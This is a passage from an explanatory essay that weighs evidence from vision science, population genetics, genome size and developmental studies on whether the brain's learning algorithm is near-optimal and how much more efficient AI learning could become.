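Learning has features of both groups. Sea slugs and bees can learn, so learning is old and has been under strong selection pressure to improve. A better learning rule also might not need exotic materials. But learning is much more complicated than detecting a photon, and a very different rule could be as hard for evolution to reach as a wheel.

Early vision is the best candidate for near-optimal learning. The retina compares the brightness at each point with the average around it, which removes much of the predictable part of the image before the signal enters the optic nerve. The first visual area of the cortex, V1, then detects features such as edges at particular angles. Cannell points out that artificial networks trained on natural images usually develop similar detectors in their first layers. According to a theory called sparse coding, these detectors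 are useful because a few such features at a time can describe most small patches of a natural scene.

Cannell also argues that the brain recognises images in close to the minimum number of sequential steps. People can recognise a complex image in a tenth of a second to a second, and each stage of processing takes about a hundredth of a second, so the brain needs only a dozen to a hundred steps.

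This is good evidence that the visual system ends up with suitable features, but weaker evidence that it learns them efficiently, because two learners can arrive at the same edge detectors after very different amounts of experience and computation. The agreement between brains and machines is also not fully independent evidence, because it appears in networks that engineers have given brain-like constraints, such as connections only between nearby points. Nor can we infer from the small number of steps how much work the brain does at each one.

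The brain's efficiency in vision doesn't prove that it learns efficiently in general. Cannell thinks it does, because the cortex uses the same kind of circuit to learn many different things. But a learning rule can suit vision, where useful data arrive every waking second, and still be poor at learning from a few decisive experiments. The assumptions built into the rule may also fit edges and surfaces much better than they fit equations.

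The brain is least likely to be near-optimal at abstract science. Modern science is about 400 years old, far too young for natural selection to have adapted the brain to it. Cannell limits his claim to tasks that mattered during evolution, and sets aside the methods people use to discover new theories. He also accepts that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a person who takes two minutes to do one multiplication uses about 1e17 FLOP, while a calculator needs very few operations. However, this example is about using a skill rather than learning one, and nobody knows how few operations it would take to learn physics.

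Natural selection has probably improved the brain's ability to learn language less than its ability to learn to see, but more than its ability to learn science. Language is much younger than vision, but people have depended on it for long enough that selection could have improved how children learn it. Large gains over the brain are therefore more plausible for learning physics or mathematics than for learning to see, and a single estimate of the possible gain could be badly wrong for both.

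## Evolutionary theory: how well natural selection searches for learning algorithms

Natural selection produced the brain's learning algorithm through several hundred million years of trial and error. Population genetics, the mathematics of how genes spread, can be used to estimate the maximum speed of such a search and to identify the kinds of improvement it tends to miss. Biologists have argued about the maximum speed since the 1950s, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

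### Selection as an optimiser

Mutations (copying errors) and the shuffling of parents' genes create variation without regard to what would be useful. The only feedback on an animal's genes is the number of offspring it leaves. This feedback is noisy, since an animal with a slightly better learning rule may still die in an accident, and its number of offspring depends on its teeth and immune system as well as its brain. It comes only about once a generation, while backpropagation can correct every connection in a network many times a second. Selection also lacks foresight, so a mutation spreads because of its immediate effects, even if it prevents something better from evolving later.

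Yudkowsky (2013) uses two standard formulas in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to show how slow natural selection is. A new mutation that gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring than average has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. Spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore dies out by chance 94% of the time. If it does spread through a population of 500,000, it takes about 875 generations, or roughly 20,000 years for humans.

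Many mutations can spread at the same time, though, so the pace of evolution depends on how many a population can handle at once.

### How fast can selection add information?

J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, argued in 1957 that replacing one version of a gene with a better one requires many deaths, because animals without the better version must die or fail to breed until none are left. A smaller advantage does not reduce the total number lost, because fewer animals are lost in each generation but the replacement takes more generations. Haldane estimated that this total is typically 30 times the size of the population. If a species can lose 10% of its members this way in each generation, it completes one replacement every 300 generations. Human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 300,000 generations ago, which leaves time for only about 1,000 replacements.

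Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured this in bits. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability of getting the same result by chance. A gene version that spreads from one copy in a million to every copy adds about 20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million. In the simplest case, the number of selective deaths Haldane calculated for the same change is ln(1,000,000), or about 14, times the population, which is the same quantity in different units. Kimura assumed that selection removes the equivalent of about a fifth of the population per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that, at that rate, higher animals have gained around 1e8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups appeared.

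Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) defends a limit he first derived in 1995. If each pair has an average of N offspring, a species can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits of information per generation in the long run. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a pair has 16 children and two survive to breed, so selection has picked one in eight, a gain of 3 bits. Worden counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed. The limit covers all the traits that selection improves, so he expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation.

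David MacKay, a physicist, got a very different answer in 1999 by modelling sexual reproduction. Suppose a genome has 10,000 positions, each with a good or a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. If the versions start out random, animals have about 5,000 good ones, give or take 50. Removing the less fit half of the population raises the average by about 40. Without sex, the descendants of the best few animals soon take over, and the population has to wait for new mutations. Sex shuffles the genomes, so the next generation again varies by about 50 and a similar gain is possible every generation. A single death removes dozens more bad versions than the average animal carries, whereas Haldane had counted separate deaths for each one.

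The gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of positions, so it is on the order of 10,000 bits for a genome with 1e8 useful bits. The table applies each rate to the human lineage.

| Basis for the estimate | Bits per generation | Total over 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 87,000 bits (11 kilobytes) |
| Worden's limit, 4 children per pair | 1 | 300,000 bits (38 kilobytes) |
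| Worden's limit, 16 children per pair | 3 | 900,000 bits (113 kilobytes) |
| MacKay's model, 1e8-bit genome | about 10,000 | 3e9 bits, 30 times what the genome could hold |

These totals cover the whole body. If a tenth of the information went to the brain, as Worden supposes for illustration, his limit would allow 4 to 11 kilobytes of new brain design since the split. On MacKay's assumptions, the speed of selection hardly limits evolution, because selection could fill the whole genome with useful information in roughly 10,000 generations.

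Even the low figures are large enough for a new learning rule, since a programmer can write backpropagation for a small network in about a kilobyte. But genes are not a programming language, and a short rule can still be very hard for natural selection to reach by small steps.

### Tuning a mechanism and inventing one

Worden calls MacKay's model absurd because it adds up the effects of genes as if they were independent. Cells depend on chains of chemical reactions, and each reaction needs a working enzyme. If one enzyme fails completely, the chain produces nothing, however good the others are. Worden thinks complex organs tolerate faults even less, because each type of nerve cell must connect to the right partners in the right way.

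He is right about new mechanisms, but that doesn't mean recombination can't help when effects multiply. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) simulated a population of only 40 with 1,000 gene positions, where the good version at each position multiplied fitness by 1.01. Selection kept the good version at about two-thirds of the positions on average, compared with half by chance. That amounts to 88 bits of information, even though individuals' fitness typically differed by only about 4%.

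Hledík and colleagues also proved a general limit on the information gained per generation. It equals the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies, or twice that when selection acts on both parents. For a breeding population of 10,000, this limit can be thousands of times higher than Worden's. Populations may fall far short of it, but weak selection on many genes comes much closer than strong selection on a few. In the extreme case of strong selection, where only carriers of one gene version can breed, the gain is one bit per unit of fitness variation. Hledík and colleagues say Kimura and Worden arrived at such strict limits because they left chance out of their models.

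Yudkowsky also argued, in a position he later changed, that selection could protect only a limited amount of DNA against new mutations, so the meaningful part of the human genome had to fit into 25 megabytes. Simulations of a sexual population, in which each pair had four children and the fitter half survived, did not match this. In one version by the programmer Wei Dai, halving the mutation rate quadrupled the amount of information that selection could maintain. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that if animals carry N harmful mutations on average, the number varies by about √N between them, so removing the half with the most mutations lowers the average by about √N in one round of deaths.

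MacKay's fast rates are therefore plausible for traits that depend on many genes with small effects. Genetic studies have found that such traits are common, and the size of a brain area and the speed at which synapses change may be among them. The computer scientist Chris Watkins makes a similar point in his talk *Precision of adaptation*. He argues that sexual populations can absorb far more information than asexual ones, but only if the genetic code spreads it over many genes.

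Inventing a mechanism is slower because its parts depend on each other. If gene version B is useful only to animals that already have version A, B cannot spread until A is common. Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify. Only about one animal in 1e12 would get all 40 bits right by chance. If the organ instead evolves in ten successive stages that each improve fitness by 2%, each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation.

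Worden says he sees no way for sex to speed this up. That is fair for a single chain of dependent steps, but a sexual population can evolve many unrelated chains at the same time, and Worden counts only one in his example. Yudkowsky concludes that complex machinery in a sexual species must be mostly old, with a small number of recent changes that are largely independent of each other. If he is right, selection could have tuned the settings of the brain's learning rule quite recently, but the rule itself is probably very old.

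### Improvements that selection misses

In small populations, chance can matter more than a mutation's usefulness in determining whether it spreads. Worden cites an estimate of about 10,000 breeding humans around 200,000 years ago. In that population, a new mutation with no effect has a 1 in 20,000 chance of eventually spreading to everyone, because each person carries two copies of most genes. A 1% advantage makes this about 400 times more likely. A 0.001% advantage makes it only about a fifth more likely, and a mutation with a 0.001% disadvantage spreads about two-thirds as often as one with that advantage. The biologist Michael Lynch calls this limit on selection the drift barrier. Bacteria live in far larger populations, so selection can act on much smaller differences between them.

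The drift barrier cannot explain a large shortfall in anything that mattered to survival. Even a thousand missed mutations, each increasing the number of offspring by 0.001%, would together add only about 1%. But the barrier applies to fitness, and a mutation that let people learn physics ten times faster might not have changed how many children they raised in the Stone Age.

The simulation by Hledík and colleagues also shows how selection can partly overcome the barrier. Each gene version had such a weak effect that chance often determined whether it spread or disappeared, but selection still firmly controlled the combined effect of all the versions.

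Path dependence can leave much larger faults in place. The nerve that controls most of a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around a large artery near the heart and goes back up to the voice box. This detour is several metres long, although the voice box is close to the brain. In the giraffe's fish ancestors, the same nerve took a direct route past the heart to the gills. As necks grew longer, the nerve only had to lengthen slightly each generation, while a new route would have required a major change in how the embryo develops.

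The brain's learning rule could be stuck in the same way. Over hundreds of millions of years, selection has adapted the rest of the brain to it, including the wiring, the signals that mark rewards and the instincts that direct an infant's attention. The beginnings of a better rule would have to work in a brain tuned for the old one. An engineer can replace the rule and retune everything else before testing the result. Gene duplication loosens this constraint somewhat, because one copy of a gene can change while the other does the original job, but every intermediate animal still has to survive.

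Selection can also work against improvements in learning that AI developers would want. Suppose a rare gene doubled the speed at which people learned but led them to have 3% fewer children, perhaps because their brains needed more food. After 100 generations, the share of people with the gene would have fallen by about 95%.

### The case for a thorough search

However, natural selection has had a very long time to improve learning, in millions of species with different bodies and ways of life. Worden points out that trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, which would have been useless without a brain to interpret what they saw. He estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since then. If a much better learning rule had been a few small steps away in any lineage, the animals that acquired it should have gained a large advantage.

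In her draft report on AI timelines, Cotra tried to estimate how much computation the whole search took. She multiplied about 1e21 animals alive at a typical moment, most of them no more complex than a tiny worm, by about 1e4 FLOP/s each, which gives 1e25 FLOP/s. Over about 1e16 seconds, or some 300 million years, that adds up to 1e41 FLOP. This equals 1e17 human lifetimes at 1e24 FLOP per lifetime.

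The estimate is very uncertain. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a similar calculation with different assumptions about neurons, and its results range from about 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP. More importantly, almost all of this computation consists of animals living their lives. A worm that searches for food uses its neurons constantly, but the outcome gives selection very little information. The total is therefore the computation needed to rerun evolution, and an engineer who wanted only a good learning algorithm could skip most of it. On the other hand, Cotra leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which a rerun would also require.

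AutoML-Zero, a system built by Google researchers in 2020, provides direct evidence that blind search can find good learning rules. It started with empty programs, changed them at random and kept those that learned simple tasks best. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation. The conditions were much easier than in nature, because the researchers supplied useful mathematical operations and selected programs directly for how well they learned, whereas natural selection favors better learning only when it leads to more offspring.

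### Crows, apes and octopuses

Intelligence has evolved more than once. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, and bird brains lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and some parrots and crows do about as well as apes on tests of planning and reasoning. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 550 million years ago. Octopuses can also solve puzzles and learn from experience, with about 500 million neurons, most of which are in their arms.

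When separate searches reach similar results, those results are less likely to be flukes and might be close to the best available. But biologists find it hard to say how separate evolution's searches were, because the common ancestor of birds, apes and octopuses already had neurons and synapses, and probably some ability to strengthen synapses through use. Sea slugs and mice use some of the same molecules to form long-term memories. Birds, apes and octopuses may have independently evolved larger brains that run versions of one ancient learning rule. If so, they are good evidence that the rule works well in larger brains, but little evidence about other rules.

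The octopus is a partial exception. In 2003, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that synapses in a part of its brain used for memory grow stronger after heavy use, much as they do in vertebrates, but largely without the NMDA channels that vertebrates often rely on. That suggests selection can produce this kind of learning through more than one chemical mechanism. But learning rules that share this general feature could still differ enormously in efficiency.

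### The argument from recent human evolution

Yudkowsky thinks the history of human evolution shows that natural selection had not come close to a limit on intelligence. Animal evolution took over 500 million years to produce an ape-like brain, then only a few million more to produce a human one. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it increased, the last stage should have taken far longer than the one before. Instead, brain size grew at a steady or even accelerating rate.

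He also argues that sharply diminishing returns would have let other species catch up. Chimpanzees would have had time to reach simple words while our ancestors struggled to get from simple words to full grammar, but humans are instead far ahead of every other species.

The obvious objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger once our ancestors competed mainly with their brains, so that far more selection went into each improvement. Yudkowsky accepts this, but replies that the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with many small adjustments. The benefit of each mutation also cannot have fallen very far, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread.

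That reply assumes that the benefit in offspring reflects a real gain in ability. Yudkowsky himself notes an exception, which is that if people chose the cleverest mates, a very small difference in intelligence could bring a large reproductive benefit. Worden similarly proposes that language evolved over up to two million years because people used it to show off their intelligence. If he is right, intelligence could have kept growing steadily even as each improvement added less practical ability than the last.

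Worden's speed limit supports a different part of Yudkowsky's case. The human brain grew rapidly for less than 1% of the time that brains have existed, so Worden calculates that at most a few percent of its design can be new. He thinks our ancestors mostly gained more circuitry of the kind they already had. He also uses the limit to reject a proposal by Noam Chomsky and colleagues that a single sudden change made grammar possible within the last 200,000 years. He calculates that if the change required 24 bits, it had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing in a population of about 8,000. But 200,000 years is about 8,000 generations. If each generation was an independent draw, as his calculation assumes, the change would probably have appeared at some point. Children are genetically very similar to their parents, so the true odds may be much worse, but his calculation does not rule out the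 proposal.

If humans are mostly scaled-up apes, our rapid rise is better evidence for the value of a larger brain than for the quality of its learning rule. A very good rule that had always had too few neurons to work with would produce the same history as a mediocre one that improved with size. Culture makes the rise even harder to interpret, because people can learn from others what no individual could discover in a lifetime. Our rapid rise still makes it unlikely that human intelligence is near a ceiling, since selection was raising it at a good pace even as larger brains made birth harder and required more food. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could learn as much as a person with fewer operations.

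### What observers should expect to see

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom showed in 2012 that we can't safely infer from the fact that human intelligence evolved that it wasn't very hard to find. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in 1e30, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did. Cotra's 1e41 FLOP is the computation used by a search that succeeded. The average computation per success could be vastly higher once we count all the planets where the search failed.

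The timing of steps in our history is still informative. Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes much longer than that on average. The few who open all five will have spent roughly 50 minutes on each lock, with about 50 minutes left over, even if one lock is usually ten times harder than another. Likewise, the very improbable steps in our history should be spread fairly evenly over the billions of years that life has existed, so such a step is unlikely to fall in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Yudkowsky thinks almost the same is true of the 50 million years he allows for the path from mouse-like ancestors to us.

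The intelligence of crows and octopuses also makes it less likely that the later stages of brain evolution required extraordinary luck. People could have evolved and asked these questions in a world without clever birds, so whatever evolved in birds after their line split from ours is not subject to the same bias. If an improbable step was needed, it probably came before our common ancestor with them, perhaps with the first complex cells.

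Observer selection also affects how intelligent we should expect to be. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. That is fewer than 500 generations, too few for a mutation with a 3% advantage to spread through half a million people. The first species able to build a civilisation would therefore build one long before selection could adapt it to science. Bostrom has suggested that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have done so. This is a good reason to expect that greater intelligence is possible, though a species barely intelligent enough for science could still have a very efficient learning rule.

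### Does a weak search give a poor result?

Even a slow, blind search like natural selection can reach an excellent design if small steps lead there and each step improves fitness. Selection should therefore be good at tuning the settings of an existing learning rule, such as how quickly synapses change or how long a trace of past activity lasts. Many genes can affect these settings, small changes to them have small effects, and bad settings harm the animal at once. For skills our ancestors needed, an engineer would probably gain little by adjusting only the settings of the brain's learning rule.

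Evolution could have missed a different learning rule however long it ran, mainly because every intermediate form had to be made from neurons, work in a living animal, and increase the animal's number of offspring. Engineers face none of these restrictions. The slow pace of selection matters less, since half a billion years allowed for plenty of changes even at Worden's rate.

We can't use population genetics to estimate how good the learning rules that evolution missed are. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that AI software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after it automates AI research, and that about four of these would only bring it level with human learning. This leaves a speculative 2 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, and population genetics is compatible with both ends of that range. If small changes to early nervous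 systems could have led to the best rule, evolution would probably have found it by now, and the remaining gains would come from better hardware, more data or a longer life.

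## Genetics and development: what a newborn inherits

Almost everything that evolution can pass on about how to learn reaches a newborn through its genome, the complete set of DNA in each cell. The human genome would fit on a cheap memory stick, while a full list of the brain's connections would fill several hundred laptops. Some researchers think the genome holds a great deal of knowledge in compressed form, so people begin life with much of their learning already done. Others think it holds very little knowledge, and that a short, powerful learning rule accounts for most of what people learn.

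### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of it, or 75 megabytes. That tenth has to cover the liver, the bones and the immune system as well as the brain. Nobody can say exactly how much of it is used for the brain, because most genes active there also work elsewhere in the body.

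In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, compared this capacity with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 1e14 synapses would take 3.7e15 bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome and 6 million times that of the preserved tenth. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The exact assumptions hardly matter. If each neuron connected only to its 100,000 nearest neighbours, each target would still take 17 bits, and the total would fall only by about half.

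For a very small brain, the genome is large enough that it could specify every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table recording whether each possible connection between them exists takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits.

A human genome has to contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Other rules depend on marker molecules on cell surfaces, which growing axons use to find their targets. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory describes a recent theory from Zador's group that cells also inherit information about position from their parent cells, which would let the same rules work in brains of very different sizes. Because the wiring grows from these rules, a newborn's wiring can't have a Kolmogorov complexity much greater than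 the length of the genome, apart from what chance and conditions in the womb add.

### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, which leaves almost no time for learning. Deer mice provide more direct evidence. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

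Natural selection should favour inborn skill. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will usually win, because more of its young survive the first month and it can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change too quickly for genes to keep up. For example, an animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

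Zador therefore compares training a neural network with evolution and lifetime learning combined. In 2019 he pointed to an image system that had needed more than 10 million labelled examples. To get that many answers, a child would have to ask a question every second for about four months. Language models have since learned mostly from unlabelled text, so labels are less important than they seemed. But they still need far more data than a child does.

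His evidence is strongest for animals that have little time to learn. He acknowledges that humans are an outlier, with an unusually long childhood, and a spider's hunting skill is weak evidence about how a person learns chemistry.

He also suggests that the bottleneck may be useful, because a short set of rules has to capture what many situations have in common. The marbled lungfish has over 40 times as much DNA as we do, so he thinks our genome could have been much larger. However, most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences with no known use. Harmful mutations also limit how much useful DNA a species can maintain, so our genome may be small simply because selection could not support a larger one.

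### Compressing a network into a small "genome"

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill a small set of wiring rules can encode. They used an ordinary neural network to perform a task and a much smaller "genome" network to generate its weights. In the simplest experiment, each neuron in the large network has a ten-digit binary label, loosely modelled on the marker molecules of real cells. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons produces all the large network's weights.

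The team starts the large network with random weights and trains it on the task for a while. They then train the small network to approximate the resulting weights, replace the large network's weights with the approximation, and repeat the cycle. For handwritten digits, they did this 500 times, using 10,000 images in each round. They then measured how well the large network performed with the weights the small one had generated, before any further training.

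| Task | Compression | Accuracy before practice | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each task. When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digits, accuracy fell to that level, so the skill depended on which neurons had which connections. In the video game BeamRider, a network could start close to its full ability even after about 3,500-fold compression.

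The results for new tasks were mixed. A network generated from the digit "genome" learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. But the photograph "genome" cut the training needed to recognise house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the weights of the photograph network worked equally well but required 92 times as many numbers.

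Compression sometimes made the knowledge more general. In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary networks often learned odd ways to move, such as sliding on the animal's back. Networks generated from a compressed "genome" made the cheetah run normally. When the team increased gravity by 50%, these networks adapted much faster than full copies of the ordinary ones, which first had to unlearn the odd movements.

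The compressed network didn't learn any faster on the photographs, which may be the most important result for headroom. The network started at a higher score, then improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had reached that score by practice. The "genome" had passed on knowledge, but not a better way of learning. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that a future version could also evolve the learning rule.

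The method is not a realistic model of evolution, because it writes what each large network has learned back into the "genome", which animals cannot do with changes in their synapses. It also compresses far less than the human genome would have to. The team argues that the smallest workable "genome" grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks should allow much higher compression ratios, but nobody has shown that this much compression would preserve complex skills. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a smaller follow-up using networks with feedback loops, again found that the compressed versions performed as well as ordinary ones on two tasks.

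### Why a few bits can replace a lot of data

The digit experiment shows how valuable a small inheritance can be. The "genome" with 322-fold compression has 1,973 adjustable numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each, while the 60,000 training images take up about 47 megabytes. A network that inherits this genome can recognise 94% of digits without having seen any of the images.

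A learner often needs a lot of data to get a little information. Suppose a coin lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time. Knowing which is only one bit of information, but a learner needs almost 7,000 tosses to get it right 95% of the time. An animal faces a similar problem when it has to choose between two foods and one is slightly more likely to make it ill. If it inherits the answer, it avoids thousands of meals of trial and error.

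A short rule can also remove a huge number of possibilities. For example, a network might have an edge detector at every point of a picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high. If each detector connects to every pixel, the network has to learn 100 million weights. If each connects only to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and all of them share the same weights, it has to learn nine. A programmer can state that rule, called convolution, in a line or two of code. Zador compares it to the kind of constraint that evolution could build into a brain.

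Inherited instincts can also influence what data an animal sees. An instinct to look at anything with two dark spots above a third would take very few bits to encode, but it would give an infant many hours of practice with faces. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that evolution may have given different brain areas different learning goals and turned them on at different ages, like a school curriculum. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a plausible way for a small amount of DNA to greatly reduce how much experience an animal needs.

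The size of the genome is therefore a poor guide to its value. By one estimate, the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, so every ten minutes an infant's eye sends the brain as much data as the genome contains. Much of that data is repetitive, while selection has kept the useful part of the genome because it helped animals survive.

### What newborns and chicks know

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues showed moving patterns to babies who were minutes old. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow one with the same features scrambled. Later experiments found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the top half, even if the patterns look nothing like faces. What they inherit may be closer to a rough visual preference than to knowledge of what a face is.

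Experiments on monkeys have produced mixed evidence for that hint. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported that monkeys that had never seen a face still preferred pictures of faces to those of objects. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues found that monkeys raised without seeing faces looked more at hands, and did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces. The later result suggests that the cortex needs experience to develop its specialised areas, even if other parts of the brain guide attention from birth.

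Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that infants have "core knowledge", a few inherited systems for understanding objects, living agents, numbers and places. Much of the evidence relies on infants' tendency to look longer at things that are new or surprising. In a 1983 experiment, Spelke and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod that moved back and forth behind a block, with only its ends visible. The infants later looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had assumed the ends belonged to a single object.

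When Alan Slater and colleagues tried this with newborns in 1990, they got the opposite result. The newborns looked longer at the complete rod, which suggests they had seen two separate pieces. Four months may be enough to learn the principle, since a baby has had about 4 million waking seconds of experience by three months. The evidence for an inherited number sense is stronger. In 2009 Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues played newborns sequences of 4 or 12 sounds, and the babies looked longer at pictures with the same number of objects. Newborns can do this only when the numbers are far apart, so the ability falls far short of arithmetic.

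Researchers can control a chick's experience much more completely than a baby's. Chicks can walk soon after hatching and will follow the first large moving thing they see. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found in 2005 that chicks from dark incubators preferred dots that traced an animal's movements to dots that moved in other ways. These chicks had no earlier visual experience to learn from, so the preference was almost certainly innate.

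Justin Wood kept newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was an image on a screen, shown from a narrow range of angles. The chicks could still recognise the object from new angles. His laboratory later found that chicks did much worse if the object had not moved smoothly, so they seem to learn to recognise objects by watching how views change over time. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood trained a general-purpose type of neural network on simulated views from such a chamber. It also learned to recognise the object from new angles, although the researchers hadn't built in any knowledge of objects. An animal can therefore appear to have inherited an ability that a general learning rule could have acquired from a little suitable data.

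### Evolution as pretraining

AI developers call the long first stage of training "pretraining". After it, a model can learn a new task from relatively few examples. On one view, evolution pretrained humans in the same way. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, whose settings natural selection adjusted much as training adjusts a network's weights.

If this is right, the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime leaves out evolution's share of the learning, which engineers would have to replace. But the brain's learning rule could be mediocre and still produce capable adults, because the brain starts with such good priors. A machine that combined similar priors with a better rule might learn far more efficiently than a person.

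### Learning from scratch

Byrnes rejects the comparison with pretraining. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume is useless at first and becomes useful only by learning. This includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions. The genome still supplies their learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as how quickly each area learns. Byrnes compares these regions to a blank flash drive, which is carefully designed but holds no files.

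Byrnes thinks the rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth and produces any useful behaviour that an animal has not learned. For example, a mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. Byrnes can therefore accept most of Zador's examples of instinct, but he objects that Zador discusses learning in the brain as a whole and overlooks the possibility that the cortex and brainstem differ completely in this respect.

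The size of the genome can't settle this argument. One percent of the 75 megabytes that selection preserves could hold more than 90 networks as large as the 8-kilobyte digit "genome". The genome is too small to list a person's adult knowledge, but it has plenty of room for useful hints, even in the cortex.

Byrnes relies more on anatomy. Areas of cortex that handle vision, sound and language look much alike, which makes sense if each runs a similar learning rule on different data. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons that appear to mix nearby inputs at random. If the mixing is random, the genome cannot specify what any particular output will mean, so the neurons that receive these outputs have to learn how to use them. He also cites fruit flies with identical genes whose equivalent neurons have different connections.

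*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that is not yet peer-reviewed, adds evidence from new atlases of the mouse brain. Most types of neuron are in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum repeat a much smaller set many times. Chen and Macosko argue that evolution could enlarge the human cortex quickly because making more copies of the same circuit requires little new genetic information. This fits Byrnes's division well. But the number of cell types does not measure inherited knowledge, since cells of the same type could have innate connections that differ from place to place.

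Some findings are harder to classify. Rats begin to form an internal map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest. They do this using the hippocampus, which Byrnes counts among the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. He could reply that the rat inherits the ability to make maps but has to learn each one. Infants may also learn before birth. Waves of activity cross the retina before the eyes first open, and may train the visual system on patterns that the body produces. Byrnes's view becomes difficult to test if it allows this much inherited design and early learning. Evidence that a newborn's cortex directs a useful behaviour it has had no chance to learn would clearly count against the view, but Byrnes notes that it is hard to trace a newborn's behaviour to one part of the brain.

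If Byrnes is right, 1e24 FLOP is close to all the computation needed to learn what an adult knows, and a compact algorithm can do that learning. He expects the algorithm to be fairly simple, because people invented quantum mechanics, which was nothing like the problems our ancestors faced. He thinks they could have done so only with a learning rule based on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and things are made of other things. Engineers could use the same rule without repeating evolution, although even a short algorithm can be extremely hard to find.

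On this view, the brain is easier to match but harder to surpass. If the cortex learns so much with so little inherited knowledge, its learning rule must be very good, and Byrnes expects only small gains from a better design. On the pretraining view, the brain is harder to match, but there is less reason to think that its learning rule is close to the best. The two views differ least on modern science, since nobody inherits knowledge of chemistry, though inherited ideas about objects and numbers may help people start learning it.

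### Software without a genome

Neither view limits machines to rules that fit in a genome. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* points out that the brain's learning algorithm cannot exceed about a billion bits, while AI systems could write far longer ones, or even build knowledge directly into them. Its guess is that fundamental improvements to the algorithm would make learning 3 to 30 times more efficient, and that escaping the brain's physical constraints, including its inability to use the same weights in several places at once, would add another factor of 3 to 100.

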